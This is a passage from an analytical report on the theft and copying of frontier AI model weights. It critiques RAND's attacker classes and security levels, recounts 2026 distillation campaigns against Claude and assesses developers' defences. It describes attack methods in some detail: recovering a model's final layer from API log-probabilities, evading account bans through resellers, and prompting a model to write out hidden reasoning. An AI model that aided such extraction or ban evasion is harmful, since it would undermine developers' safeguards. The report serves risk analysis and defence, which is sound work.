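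The way RAND collected the scores also limits their precision. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong, so an unchallenged score might have had broad support or just received little attention. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so RAND settled on what it called a conceptual "center of mass" rather than an average. It also set aside opinions that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that criminals could not do something they had already done. That is sensible, but it probably raises the scores a little, because a known attack can disprove a claim that something is infeasible, but there is hardly any evidence that could disprove a claim that it is easy.

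The report is inconsistent even about its headline figure, the number of vectors that are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but open to states. The body gives eight, the summary about a dozen, and the published table nine. The difference does not change the argument, but it is a reason not to read much into a single point on the scale.

A more practical problem is that the lowest score, 1, covers everything from impossible to a 20% chance of success. RAND calls a vector with this score "likely infeasible", and generally leaves the matching defence out of the security level meant for that class of attacker. But a popular target faces many attempts. Vectors with a 0.5% and a 15% chance of success per attempt would both score 1, yet over ten independent attempts the chance of at least one success is about 5% for the first and about 80% for the second. RAND warns that many attempts raise the overall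 chance, but readers can't tell from its table whether a score of 1 means a negligible risk or a serious one.

### Money, skill and access on one scale

RAND designed the classes so that each includes all the abilities of the ones below it. This works reasonably well for money and staff but badly for access, which an attacker can have without either. OC3 includes both a disgruntled researcher, who may know little about hacking and have no budget, and a crime syndicate, which may have ten experts and no way into the building.

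RAND grouped the insider with the syndicate because, as Nevo explained to Rodriguez and Harris, a developer has to assume that both will get past its first line of defence. The insider is already inside, and the syndicate can use flaws that nobody else knows about. Many of the same defences help against both, at a similar cost, so the grouping makes sense for a company planning its security budget.

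It makes less sense for estimating risk, because the threats from insiders and crime syndicates grow for different reasons. If a company doubles the number of people with access, it roughly doubles the risk of insider theft, as long as each person's chance of stealing the model is small, without changing the number of crime syndicates. If stolen models become more valuable, more syndicates might try to steal them, while most employees might stay as loyal as before.

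Each score describes whichever attacker in the class is best at that vector. OC3 scores 4 for finding and using unknown software flaws, which fits a syndicate, and 5 for extending access that an attacker already has, which might be easiest for an insider. Together, the OC3 scores therefore describe an attacker with a syndicate's skills and an employee's access. Such an attacker could exist if a syndicate recruited an employee, but most OC3 attackers are weaker.

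Some real attackers don't fit any of RAND's categories. The forum group that used Claude Mythos Preview presumably had very little money, which suggests OC1 or OC2. RAND gives both a score of 1 for getting in through a vendor, but one member's contractor login made the whole group much more capable. RAND's insiders are people within the organisation, and its example is a senior researcher. A contractor's employee with access to a hosted model falls somewhere between an insider and an ordinary hacker.

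RAND's scores for extortion are also hard to reconcile with the rest of its report. OC1 and OC2 both get a 1, yet in describing this vector RAND writes that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten to stab them. Such a threat takes no hacking skill and very little money. RAND does not explain the low scores, which may mean that amateurs would not know whom to threaten or would not dare to.

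Later work by RAND suggests that the 2024 scores may be too low for weak attackers who target people. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same five classes to the theft of research methods, they listed 44 vectors, and their participants rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5. Part of the difference is that an employee can pass on a method much more easily than a model. But an employee whom an amateur can persuade to talk might also hand over a password, which would count as progress towards the weights under RAND's definition.

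### States and the limits of the evidence

The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, and more about ordinary hacking than about spying, break-ins and suppliers. Nevo's explanation to Rodriguez and Harris was that companies see tens of thousands of weak attacks every year and can study them, but detect very few of the strongest.

The experts' views ranged from thinking that standard industry practice would stop even the most capable states to thinking that nothing physically possible would. Nevo regarded the first view as plainly wrong, given how many well-defended organisations states have already broken into. The second seemed overstated, because states are known to have wanted some secrets and failed to get them. Even without these extremes, the range is very wide. The table gives one number for each vector and class and doesn't show how far apart the experts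 were, so a 3 for OC5 might mean that most of them said 3 or that half said 1 and half said 5. The experts did agree about how uncertain they were on AI-specific attacks.

RAND argues that judging a system's security by the cost of breaking in underestimates states, which develop tools once and use them many times. For example, a zero-day, a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about, sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. If a state pays $500,000 for one in a popular browser and uses it in 50 operations, the flaw costs only $10,000 per operation, which is within the budget of an OC2 attacker. Each use carries the risk that a victim may discover the flaw and have it fixed, but earlier RAND research found a median of five years between an attacker's discovery of a zero-day and its detection by someone else.

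States can also get zero-days without buying or finding them. China requires researchers to report software flaws to the government before they tell the company responsible, and RAND cites reports that the government uses some of them for attacks. Several layers of defence may stop a criminal with two zero-days, who will run out of flaws to exploit, but a state with 50 may have one for every layer.

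No table of known vectors can include methods that only a state knows about. In the late 1980s academics published differential cryptanalysis, which could break most of the ciphers then in use. It later emerged that IBM had discovered it by 1974 and that the US National Security Agency had known about it even earlier. For more than a decade, an outside expert's list of ways to break a cipher would have left out one of the best. RAND expects similar gaps in its own list, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. The scores for OC5 are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

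RAND also assumes that the state is foreign and acts in secret. A developer's own government may have easier options, such as ordering the company to hand over access or sending soldiers to the data centre. During the coup in Myanmar in 2021, armed soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint.

The scores also date from 2024, when RAND warned that seven of them could change very quickly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific vectors. AI can now replace skilled attackers, and can find and exploit flaws faster than teams of human experts, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an overview from the Washington think tank CSIS. A working draft on AI security policy by ekr (2026) concludes that the situation currently favours attackers and may do so for some time. These advances undermine the definitions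 of the classes as well as the scores, since the work of ten experienced professionals may no longer require ten people or $1 million.

The target has also changed, by becoming harder to attack. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the security of leading AI companies at roughly SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. If that is right, RAND's scores, which assume a company at SL1, overstate what an OC3 attacker could do to one of those companies. Nobody has published a full set of new scores that accounts for both changes. The rows for finding software flaws and writing convincing fake emails are probably the most out of date, because AI does that work well. Bribing an engineer or breaking into a data centre still takes people willing to risk prison, so those rows are probably the least out of date.

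## Copying a model through its own interface

Most of the routes on RAND's list require the attacker to get past a defence. Copying a model by questioning it may not, because the developer sells the answers. The attacker can use the answers to work out some of the model's weights, which is called extraction, or to train another model, with its own weights, to copy the original's abilities, which is called distillation.

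### Recovering weights from answers

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) were the first to recover actual weights from commercial language models this way. Their method relies on how a model's last layer scores every token (a word or part of one) in the model's vocabulary as a candidate to come next. The layer multiplies a list of *h* numbers, which sums up the text so far, by a grid of weights with one row per token. LLaMA has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, but *h* is at most 8,192, so the 32,000 scores can't all vary independently. Similarly, a point on a tilted sheet of glass has three coordinates, but any two of them determine the third.

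If an attacker collects the scores for more and more random texts, eventually each new list of scores is a combination of earlier ones. This happens after *h* lists. The same lists reveal the grid of weights, apart from an unknown *h* × *h* transformation. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models, and for five of them their estimate of *h* was within one of the true value. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

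Commercial services did not return full lists of scores. But OpenAI and Google let users see the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and raise or lower the chances of particular tokens, and the team could combine these features to reconstruct the remaining scores. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the whole last layer of two small models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only *h*, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed that the values of *h* were correct.

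Both companies then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. For example, refusing requests that use both features at once makes the attack about ten times as expensive.

The last layer holds only a tiny share of a large model's weights. In the largest LLaMA, it has about 262 million (8,192 × 32,000) of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4%. The other layers are harder to recover because they contain non-linear steps, which the algebra can't undo, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to get past them. Earlier researchers had recovered entire networks from the answers the networks gave, but only small networks of a simpler kind. A rival who copies the last layer mostly gains a clue to the model's size.

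Extraction aims for what Carlini and colleagues call fidelity, meaning a copy that gives the same output as the original for every input. Someone who wants a useful product can settle for accuracy, meaning a copy that does about as well as the original on the tasks that matter. Accuracy is much easier to achieve, and distillation can achieve it without recovering any of the original's weights.

### Training a student on a teacher's answers

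The procedure for training a language model on text is the same whoever wrote the text. A distiller sends prompts to a strong model (the teacher), saves the answers, and trains a weaker model (the student) to produce similar ones. The student can differ from the teacher in size and design, so the distiller never needs the teacher's weights.

The distiller can also use the teacher for more than imitation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that made Claude grade answers so that another model could learn from the grades by trial and error. Other prompts had Claude write tens of thousands of practice tasks. A student that practises on good tasks with accurate grades might even overtake its teacher at some of them.

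DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model shows how well distillation can work when the same company owns both models. DeepSeek trained several smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems. The same starting model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead. But DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning to work with, and a closed model's developer usually hides at least some of the reasoning from customers.

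The student's starting point also matters. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes how two commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that a search engine can compare, were copied for less than $300 each. Cohere's model was easier to copy than OpenAI's, probably because Cohere had built it on a variant of BERT, the open model from which the students also started. Embedding models reveal an unusual amount, though, because customers receive their full numerical output, while a chatbot's customers receive only the words.

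A distilled student usually falls short of its teacher in several ways. It learns mainly what the distiller asked about, so a student trained on coding answers may gain little in medicine. A much smaller student may not be able to store all of the teacher's knowledge. The student's developer still has to pay for a base model and the chips to train it. As Anthropic points out, the teacher's safeguards probably won't carry over unless the developer reproduces them.

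### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its later accusations against Alibaba involved far more traffic. The table below gives Anthropic's figures, in which an exchange is one prompt and its answer.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Not given separately |
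| Moonshot AI | Before late February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | Over 13 million | Not given separately |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |

The first Alibaba figure comes from a letter that Anthropic sent to two US senators in June, according to a news report carried by Euronext. The second comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), as reported by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added together. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) puts the total for all five campaigns in the September report at nearly 200 million exchanges, about three quarters of them from Alibaba.

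Each account in the June letter averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer could easily produce. Accounts in the September figures averaged several hundred a day, which should be much easier to spot. Either the operators became less careful, or Anthropic counted accounts differently.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The developers got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. But when Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

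Other American developers have reported similar activity. According to The News, OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions. Google Cloud described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning. Google says it recognised the campaign in real time.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and put the campaigns' total at billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also allege that specific models were used to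 train others, such as Claude Fable 5 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

Some details in the agencies' account don't fit together. They write that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or combined several campaigns into one account. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model. Several companies support the main accusation with evidence of their own, so these slips don't undermine it, but they are a reason not to rely on any single pairing of teacher and student.

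Outsiders can't check most of that evidence. Anthropic says it traced accounts to particular laboratories through network addresses and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it supports American limits on chip exports to China and argues that distillation explains much of the progress that might otherwise suggest the limits have failed.

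None of the six firms responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress to its own technological strength. The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, some of them on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

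The ministry is right about the technique. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and says that leading developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. It objects to the lack of consent, since these customers allegedly used false accounts and broke its terms of service. Fortune (2026) notes that the line between this and standard industry practice is blurred. Anthropic's own record also makes its complaint less sympathetic, since in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. For a risk model, the legal question matters mostly because it affects what a developer can do about the copying, since the student model learns the same things with or without the developer's consent.

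### How much the students gained

The agencies say that distillation significantly shortened the firms' development and cut their costs, but they don't estimate by how much. They also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of getting data by distillation. In April the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That claim is cautious about whether the models do match, and it doesn't separate the effect of distillation from that of the firms' own research. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures also don't quantify distillation's role in China's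 wider AI sector.

Properly measuring how much a teacher's answers helped would require training the same student twice, once with them and once without. Only the accused firms could do this with their own models, and they have little reason to publish the result. The number of exchanges is a poor substitute, because developers use such data late in training, when a small amount of good material can make a large difference. Even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude could therefore have mattered, though a modern training run uses trillions of tokens. DeepSeek's own students improved a great deal with 800,000 examples. Campaigns of millions of exchanges therefore probably helped, at least with coding and the use of software tools, their main targets. It is not known whether they saved the firms weeks or a year.

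Many of the student models clearly have open weights. DeepSeek published the weights of V3 and R1, Moonshot those of Kimi K2, and MiniMax those of M2. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models but keeps some for its own service. Some abilities of closed models have therefore probably become publicly available without any leak of weights, though after a delay and mixed with what the students' developers achieved themselves.

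### Putting a number on partial copying

For a developer with millions of customers, the chance that somebody distils its model at least a little is close to 100%, so that probability is not worth estimating. A more useful quantity is the share of the gap between student and teacher that distillation closes on a particular test:

*c* = (student's score after − student's score before) / (teacher's score − student's score before)

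If the student starts at 40%, the teacher scores 80% and the student ends at 70%, then *c* is 0.75. The same student might have a *c* of 0.1 on another test, so a single figure for the whole model would hide this variation. The "before" score should be what the student would have reached with the same effort but no teacher. Otherwise, *c* includes gains from the student's own training as well as from distillation.

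The number of answers a distiller gets depends on how quickly the developer blocks accounts and whether the distiller replaces them. Suppose a distiller has 1,000 accounts, each sending 100 prompts a day, and the developer has a 5% chance each day of catching each account. An account then lasts 20 days on average, and the distiller gets about 2 million answers. If the daily chance of detection is 20%, it gets about 500,000. But a distiller that replaces every banned account gets 100,000 answers a day in both cases, although the higher detection rate means it needs 200 new accounts a day instead of 50. Blocking therefore works mainly by making distillation more expensive, unless the developer can also shut down the resellers or make new accounts hard to open. American developers and the US government were clamping down on such tactics in November, according to The Information's *Chinese AI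 Firms Confront Dire Future*.

More answers help less and less, because later ones increasingly repeat what the student has already learned. A simple curve with this property is

*c* = *m* × (1 − e^(−*uN*/*K*))

Here *N* is the number of exchanges, and *m* is the most that this student could gain, given its size and its developer's skill. *K* sets how many exchanges the student needs to achieve most of that gain, and *u* is the usefulness of each answer, with 1 for an answer that includes the teacher's full reasoning. The table uses *m* = 0.6 and *K* = 5 million, and assumes that hiding the reasoning halves *u*. All three numbers are guesses, chosen only to show the curve's shape.

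| Exchanges | Share of the gap closed, reasoning visible | Share of the gap closed, reasoning hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11% | 6% |
| 5 million | 38% | 24% |
| 15 million | 57% | 47% |
| 150 million | 60% | 60% |

On these assumptions, a developer prevents most of the copying by stopping a campaign at 1 million exchanges instead of 5 million, but almost none by stopping it at 15 million instead of 150 million. Hiding the model's reasoning helps against a small campaign, but a large enough one makes up for the missing reasoning with more exchanges. Distillers can also try to recover the reasoning. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write it out step by step.

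The agencies also recommend reducing *u* by subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that honest customers would get worse answers whenever the developer wrongly suspected them. Suppose a service has a million honest accounts and 25,000 fraudulent ones, and its detector flags 90% of the fraudulent accounts and 1% of the honest ones. Nearly a third of the accounts receiving altered answers would then be honest. Distillers might also notice the changes, since the agencies report that distillers test the quality of the answers they receive.

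Brown and colleagues assume that a thief with only part of the weights has very little, so a defender who interrupts the transfer at 90% prevents nearly all the harm. A distiller who loses access after 90% of its planned exchanges, by contrast, already has nearly everything it wanted. A complete file also gives the thief abilities it hasn't thought to ask about and a starting point for further training.

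To include distillation alongside theft in a model of yearly risk, an analyst has to choose a threshold for success, such as closing at least half the gap on a test of hacking skill. The probability of reaching it then mostly reflects uncertainty about how well distillation works. Suppose a campaign obtains 15 million exchanges with the reasoning visible, *m* is still 0.6, and *K* is equally likely to be 1, 5, 25 or 125 million. The student closes 60%, 57%, 27% or 7% of the gap, respectively. The chance of closing at least half the gap is therefore 50%, but lowering the threshold to a quarter raises the estimated risk to 75% without any new information about the attackers.

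The threshold also has to specify which model is being distilled. Anthropic warned in a June letter that Alibaba's campaign would help China reach the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview sooner, according to Lawfare. But a distiller can query only the models it has access to, and Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected companies. Distilling a weaker Claude model might give a Chinese developer a better base for developing those abilities itself, but it would not copy them directly. A developer can keep its best model away from distillers by not selling access to it, but it then gives up the revenue.

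## Security levels and how well developers are defended

RAND's feasibility scores assume a target with only basic security. To estimate the risk to a particular developer, an analyst also has to know how much better its defences are than that. RAND proposed five security levels for this, SL1 to SL5. Each level should stop the attacker class with the same number.

### What each level adds

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions | Independent layers of defence |
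|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two-step logins, regular software updates, access logs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Weights only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Far fewer people and programs with access to the weights, checks on suppliers | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, encryption of the weights during use | 4 |
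| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access | 8 |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. A company gets much of SL1 by using modern cloud services and switching on their security features, but RAND considers this enough to stop only the most trivial attackers. SL2 is mostly standard good practice applied everywhere, because a professional hacker will look for whatever the security team has forgotten. The developer must also move all copies of the weights onto a small number of monitored machines. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

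At SL3 the developer has to assume that an attacker already has something unexpected, such as an employee's login or a secret software flaw. It responds mainly by cutting the number of people and programs that can touch the weights. Staff use a restricted interface that makes copying the weights difficult, and sensitive operations need more than one person's approval. The developer also has to hold its suppliers to its own security standard. RAND includes air conditioning suppliers in this, since thieves got into the retailer Target through one.

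At SL4, the developer no longer relies on ordinary software at the most critical points. RAND calls for hardware limits on how much data can leave a server, because a software limit is useless once an intruder controls the program. It also calls for confidential computing, in which the processor decrypts data only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, but it was not ready for commercial use in mid-2024.

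According to RAND, SL5 was out of reach, and developers would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it. The main difficulty is securing the copies that serve customers, because unlike a master copy, they can't be locked in a room with no network connection. RAND recommends developing a tamper-resistant device that runs the model but never releases the weights it holds. *AI Security Priorities* also proposes protecting weights with dedicated hardware, and describes defending them against the strongest attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security.

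The number of independent layers rises so quickly because a state may have a secret way through several of them. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting through any one layer. If the layers are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is 4% with two, 0.16% with four and about 0.0003% with eight. But if there is also a 1% chance that a single failure, such as a corrupt administrator, opens every layer at once, the total chance stays above 1% however many layers the developer adds.

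### Why a checklist does not prove a level

RAND defines each level by the attackers a system can stop. A system is at SL3 if it can "likely thwart" crime syndicates and insiders, whatever equipment it uses. RAND also lists measures for each level as a benchmark, estimating the minimum that such a system would need. It says these measures are not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

A developer could therefore have every measure on the SL3 list without reaching SL3. It might install a good alarm system but ignore the alarms, or overlook a spare copy of the weights. A developer might also lack some of the listed measures but stop the same attackers in other ways. The lists are more useful for finding weaknesses, since a developer that lacks many of the measures is probably below the level.

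The experts largely agreed on the lists of security measures for SL1 and SL2 and argued about the details of SL3. They were as divided over SL4 and SL5 as they were over what states can do. They agreed more about which measures belonged on each list than about which contributed most to security, so it is hard to say how much a single missing measure matters.

Another problem for a risk model is that RAND attaches no number to the word "likely". If a system stops 80% of the operations against it, the chance that at least one of five independent operations succeeds is 67%. If it stops 99%, the chance is 5%. A developer could reasonably claim SL3 for either system. The definition of SL5 is even looser, requiring only that someone "could plausibly" claim the system stops most top-priority operations.

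### Protecting what researchers know

A developer that protects its weights can still lose the methods it used to make them. After a workshop with 20 experts in May 2025, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's scale to these methods, which they call algorithmic insights. Their five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker. Each level adds to the measures that protect weights. A developer can aim for a different level for each asset, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its methods.

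Six of the 44 attack vectors are new. They include reading a researcher's screen over their shoulder, drawing secrets out of someone in conversation, and getting secrets from former employees. Some older vectors also become more dangerous when the target is knowledge rather than weights. For example, a hidden microphone can record an explanation of a new training method, but it can't copy a terabyte of weights.

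Some of the most valuable methods are easy to explain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism, which is central to modern language models and simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call. A company's own AI assistant can also leak a method if it has read all the company's code and answers a question from an employee who should not know about the project.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that nobody has all of it. At ISL2, developers informally limit information to the teams that need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments with their own confidentiality agreements. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, and the developer restricts foreign travel and makes staff take holidays so that anything odd they have been doing comes to light. ISL5 rules out remote work on the most sensitive methods and includes living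 quarters on site. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects, so these rules would slow research, and the experts disagreed about whether the added security would justify that. They also disagreed about measures such as soundproof rooms, which those from intelligence agencies mostly thought essential and some cybersecurity specialists thought unnecessary or too expensive.

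Stolen methods can also shorten a closed model's lead, the time before a rival can match it. The halving of computing needs every eight months is a roughly threefold gain each year, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that the computing developers use to train leading models grows about fivefold a year. Together, these make effective computing grow about fifteenfold a year. Suppose a developer has twice as much computing as its rival and methods a year ahead. Its total advantage is 2 × 3 = 6, which a rival growing at that rate would take about eight months to make up (ln 6 / ln 15 = 0.66 years). If the rival steals the methods, the advantage falls to 2 and the lead to about three months.

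This simple calculation assumes that the rival can use the methods at once, but in practice it would need engineers who understood them and time to train a new model. The theft would also matter less if the rival was about to discover the same methods independently. But stolen methods can improve every model the rival trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. As with distillation, a rival that publishes its own weights would make some of those gains public.

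### How well developers are defended in late 2026

Most of what developers have published about their security consists of promises. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers had committed to protecting their weights from crime syndicates and insiders, which is the aim of SL3, while others had made no public commitment on security. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to RAND's scale and recommends SL2 for models with certain dangerous abilities and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

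*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that pledges to adopt security measures based on RAND's report "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are good at certain dangerous tasks. The developer says these measures will make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers "and eventually state-level actors". The pledge scored 0% for quantitative targets, and without a target it is hard to tell whether the developer has kept its word. The developer would begin this work only once it had a model worth stealing, but RAND warns that some changes needed for the highest security levels could take years.

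Anthropic said in an August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). It described sophisticated insiders, and states that chain together new zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no other leading developer met that standard either. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, so it has been selling such models for more than a year. The admission is fairly credible because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses. The claim about competitors is weaker evidence, since Anthropic presumably can't inspect their systems.

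The Financial Times reported on 4 December that outside reviews had reached a similar conclusion. In Faisal's summary, two people familiar with the matter placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This lack of access makes the rating uncertain, but it does not show that the rating is too low, because an outsider can miss weaknesses as easily as strengths.

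Anthropic's own report also gives the rating some support. RAND's SL3 includes defence against insiders as senior as a research team member, so a developer that can't stop sophisticated insiders may not fully meet it. But Anthropic might mean state-backed insiders, who would be closer to OC4. In that case, it could meet SL3 despite the limits it reports.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and that the government should require them to. RAND consulted her as an expert for its 2024 report, so her view is not entirely independent of the scale. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Rosen said that better security would require the companies to isolate systems, tighten control of suppliers and restrict employees' access. These are largely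 the measures that separate SL3 and SL4 from the lower levels. They could also slow the development of new models, which helps explain why competing companies have not adopted all of them.

OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). RAND's list for SL4 includes experience of dealing with intelligence agencies, so such hiring makes sense, but a few experienced recruits can't make up for hardware that the company has not installed. Developers also lack governments' classified information about threats (*International AI Safety Report 2026*), and former intelligence officers may know how a foreign service works without knowing what it is planning now.

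No independent test of a leading developer's weight security appears to be public. Incidents provide a little evidence. The Mythos group used a contractor's login, which suggests that at least one of Anthropic's suppliers fell short of the SL3 standard. But the group reached only a hosted model, and one incident isn't enough to estimate how often attempts to reach the weights would fail.

### What the law requires

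California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification. The law sets no minimum security level, so a developer could comply by promising SL2 and delivering it. But the law makes false statements about compliance risky, so a published promise should be somewhat more reliable than an ordinary press release.

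The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure behind them. Developers can sign the accompanying code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories must set a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, which is close to the definition of SL3. The code also lists specific measures, such as keeping a register of every place that holds the weights, but it allows alternatives that achieve the same aim.

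The code also requires signatories to consider other attackers they expect to face, given what their models can do. For a leading developer, these should include foreign states. The code does not require anyone to prove that an attack by a state would fail, and according to RAND, nobody could currently prove this for the most capable states.

### What it would take to check

To learn how other industries verify security, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American compliance systems in fields including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Effective systems had a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and penalties for failure. Where one of these was weak, companies more often left gaps in their security. The study then compared four approaches for AI.

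| Approach | How someone would check | Expected security | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the government | Inspections, audits, quarterly risk reports and government attempts to break in | High, including against states | High |
| Approval for sales to the federal government | Audits by approved outsiders, regular scans for flaws | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Audits by outsiders, regular scans for flaws | Medium to low | Low |
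| Voluntary cooperation with the government | No formal system | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements based on case studies and interviews, and no country has tried all four approaches on AI developers. But the main reasoning is sound. A company can decline to join a voluntary scheme if the requirements are too strict, so the scheme's organisers have an incentive to keep them mild. A law can cover every high-risk developer, but it may impose heavy costs on those that would have been safe anyway. Voluntary cooperation could still help if it gave developers access to government intelligence, staff vetting and security testers.

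An audit's reliability depends on how much access the auditors have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels that describe how far outsiders can trust an audit's findings. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lowest level, and can rule out serious deception by the company at the highest. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have an interest in more auditing, but this makes their low opinion of current audits more persuasive.

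Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. A developer might pass an inspection in March and open a new data centre in April. They recommend that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change. For weight security, one condition might be that no new supplier has gained access to the servers.

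The most direct check is to hire people to try to steal the weights. RAND's list for SL3 includes tests by an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code, and its list for SL4 includes repeated attempts to take the weights out. If ten independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). After 50 failures, the upper limit is about 6%. These figures apply only to attackers like the testers. A hired team is unlikely to threaten an engineer's family or use a state's secret zero-days, so its failures are weak evidence that an OC5 operation would fail.

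Outsiders know less about a developer's security level than about almost any other input to a risk model. They can estimate the size of a closed model's weights from open models, and the cost of a software flaw from market prices. For the security level, they rely mainly on promises, one company's admissions and anonymous accounts of external reviews. Developers know more, but they have a legitimate reason to keep the details secret, since a precise list of weaknesses would help an attacker.

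The missing information can change the estimated risk more than any refinement of the mathematics. Suppose three crime syndicates each try once a year to steal a developer's weights, and each attempt has a 60% chance of success against SL2 and 15% against SL3. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 94% at SL2 and 39% at SL3. With these made-up success rates, the chance for a company "at or just below" SL3 could be anywhere between those two figures.

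## From one attack to the chance of theft in a year

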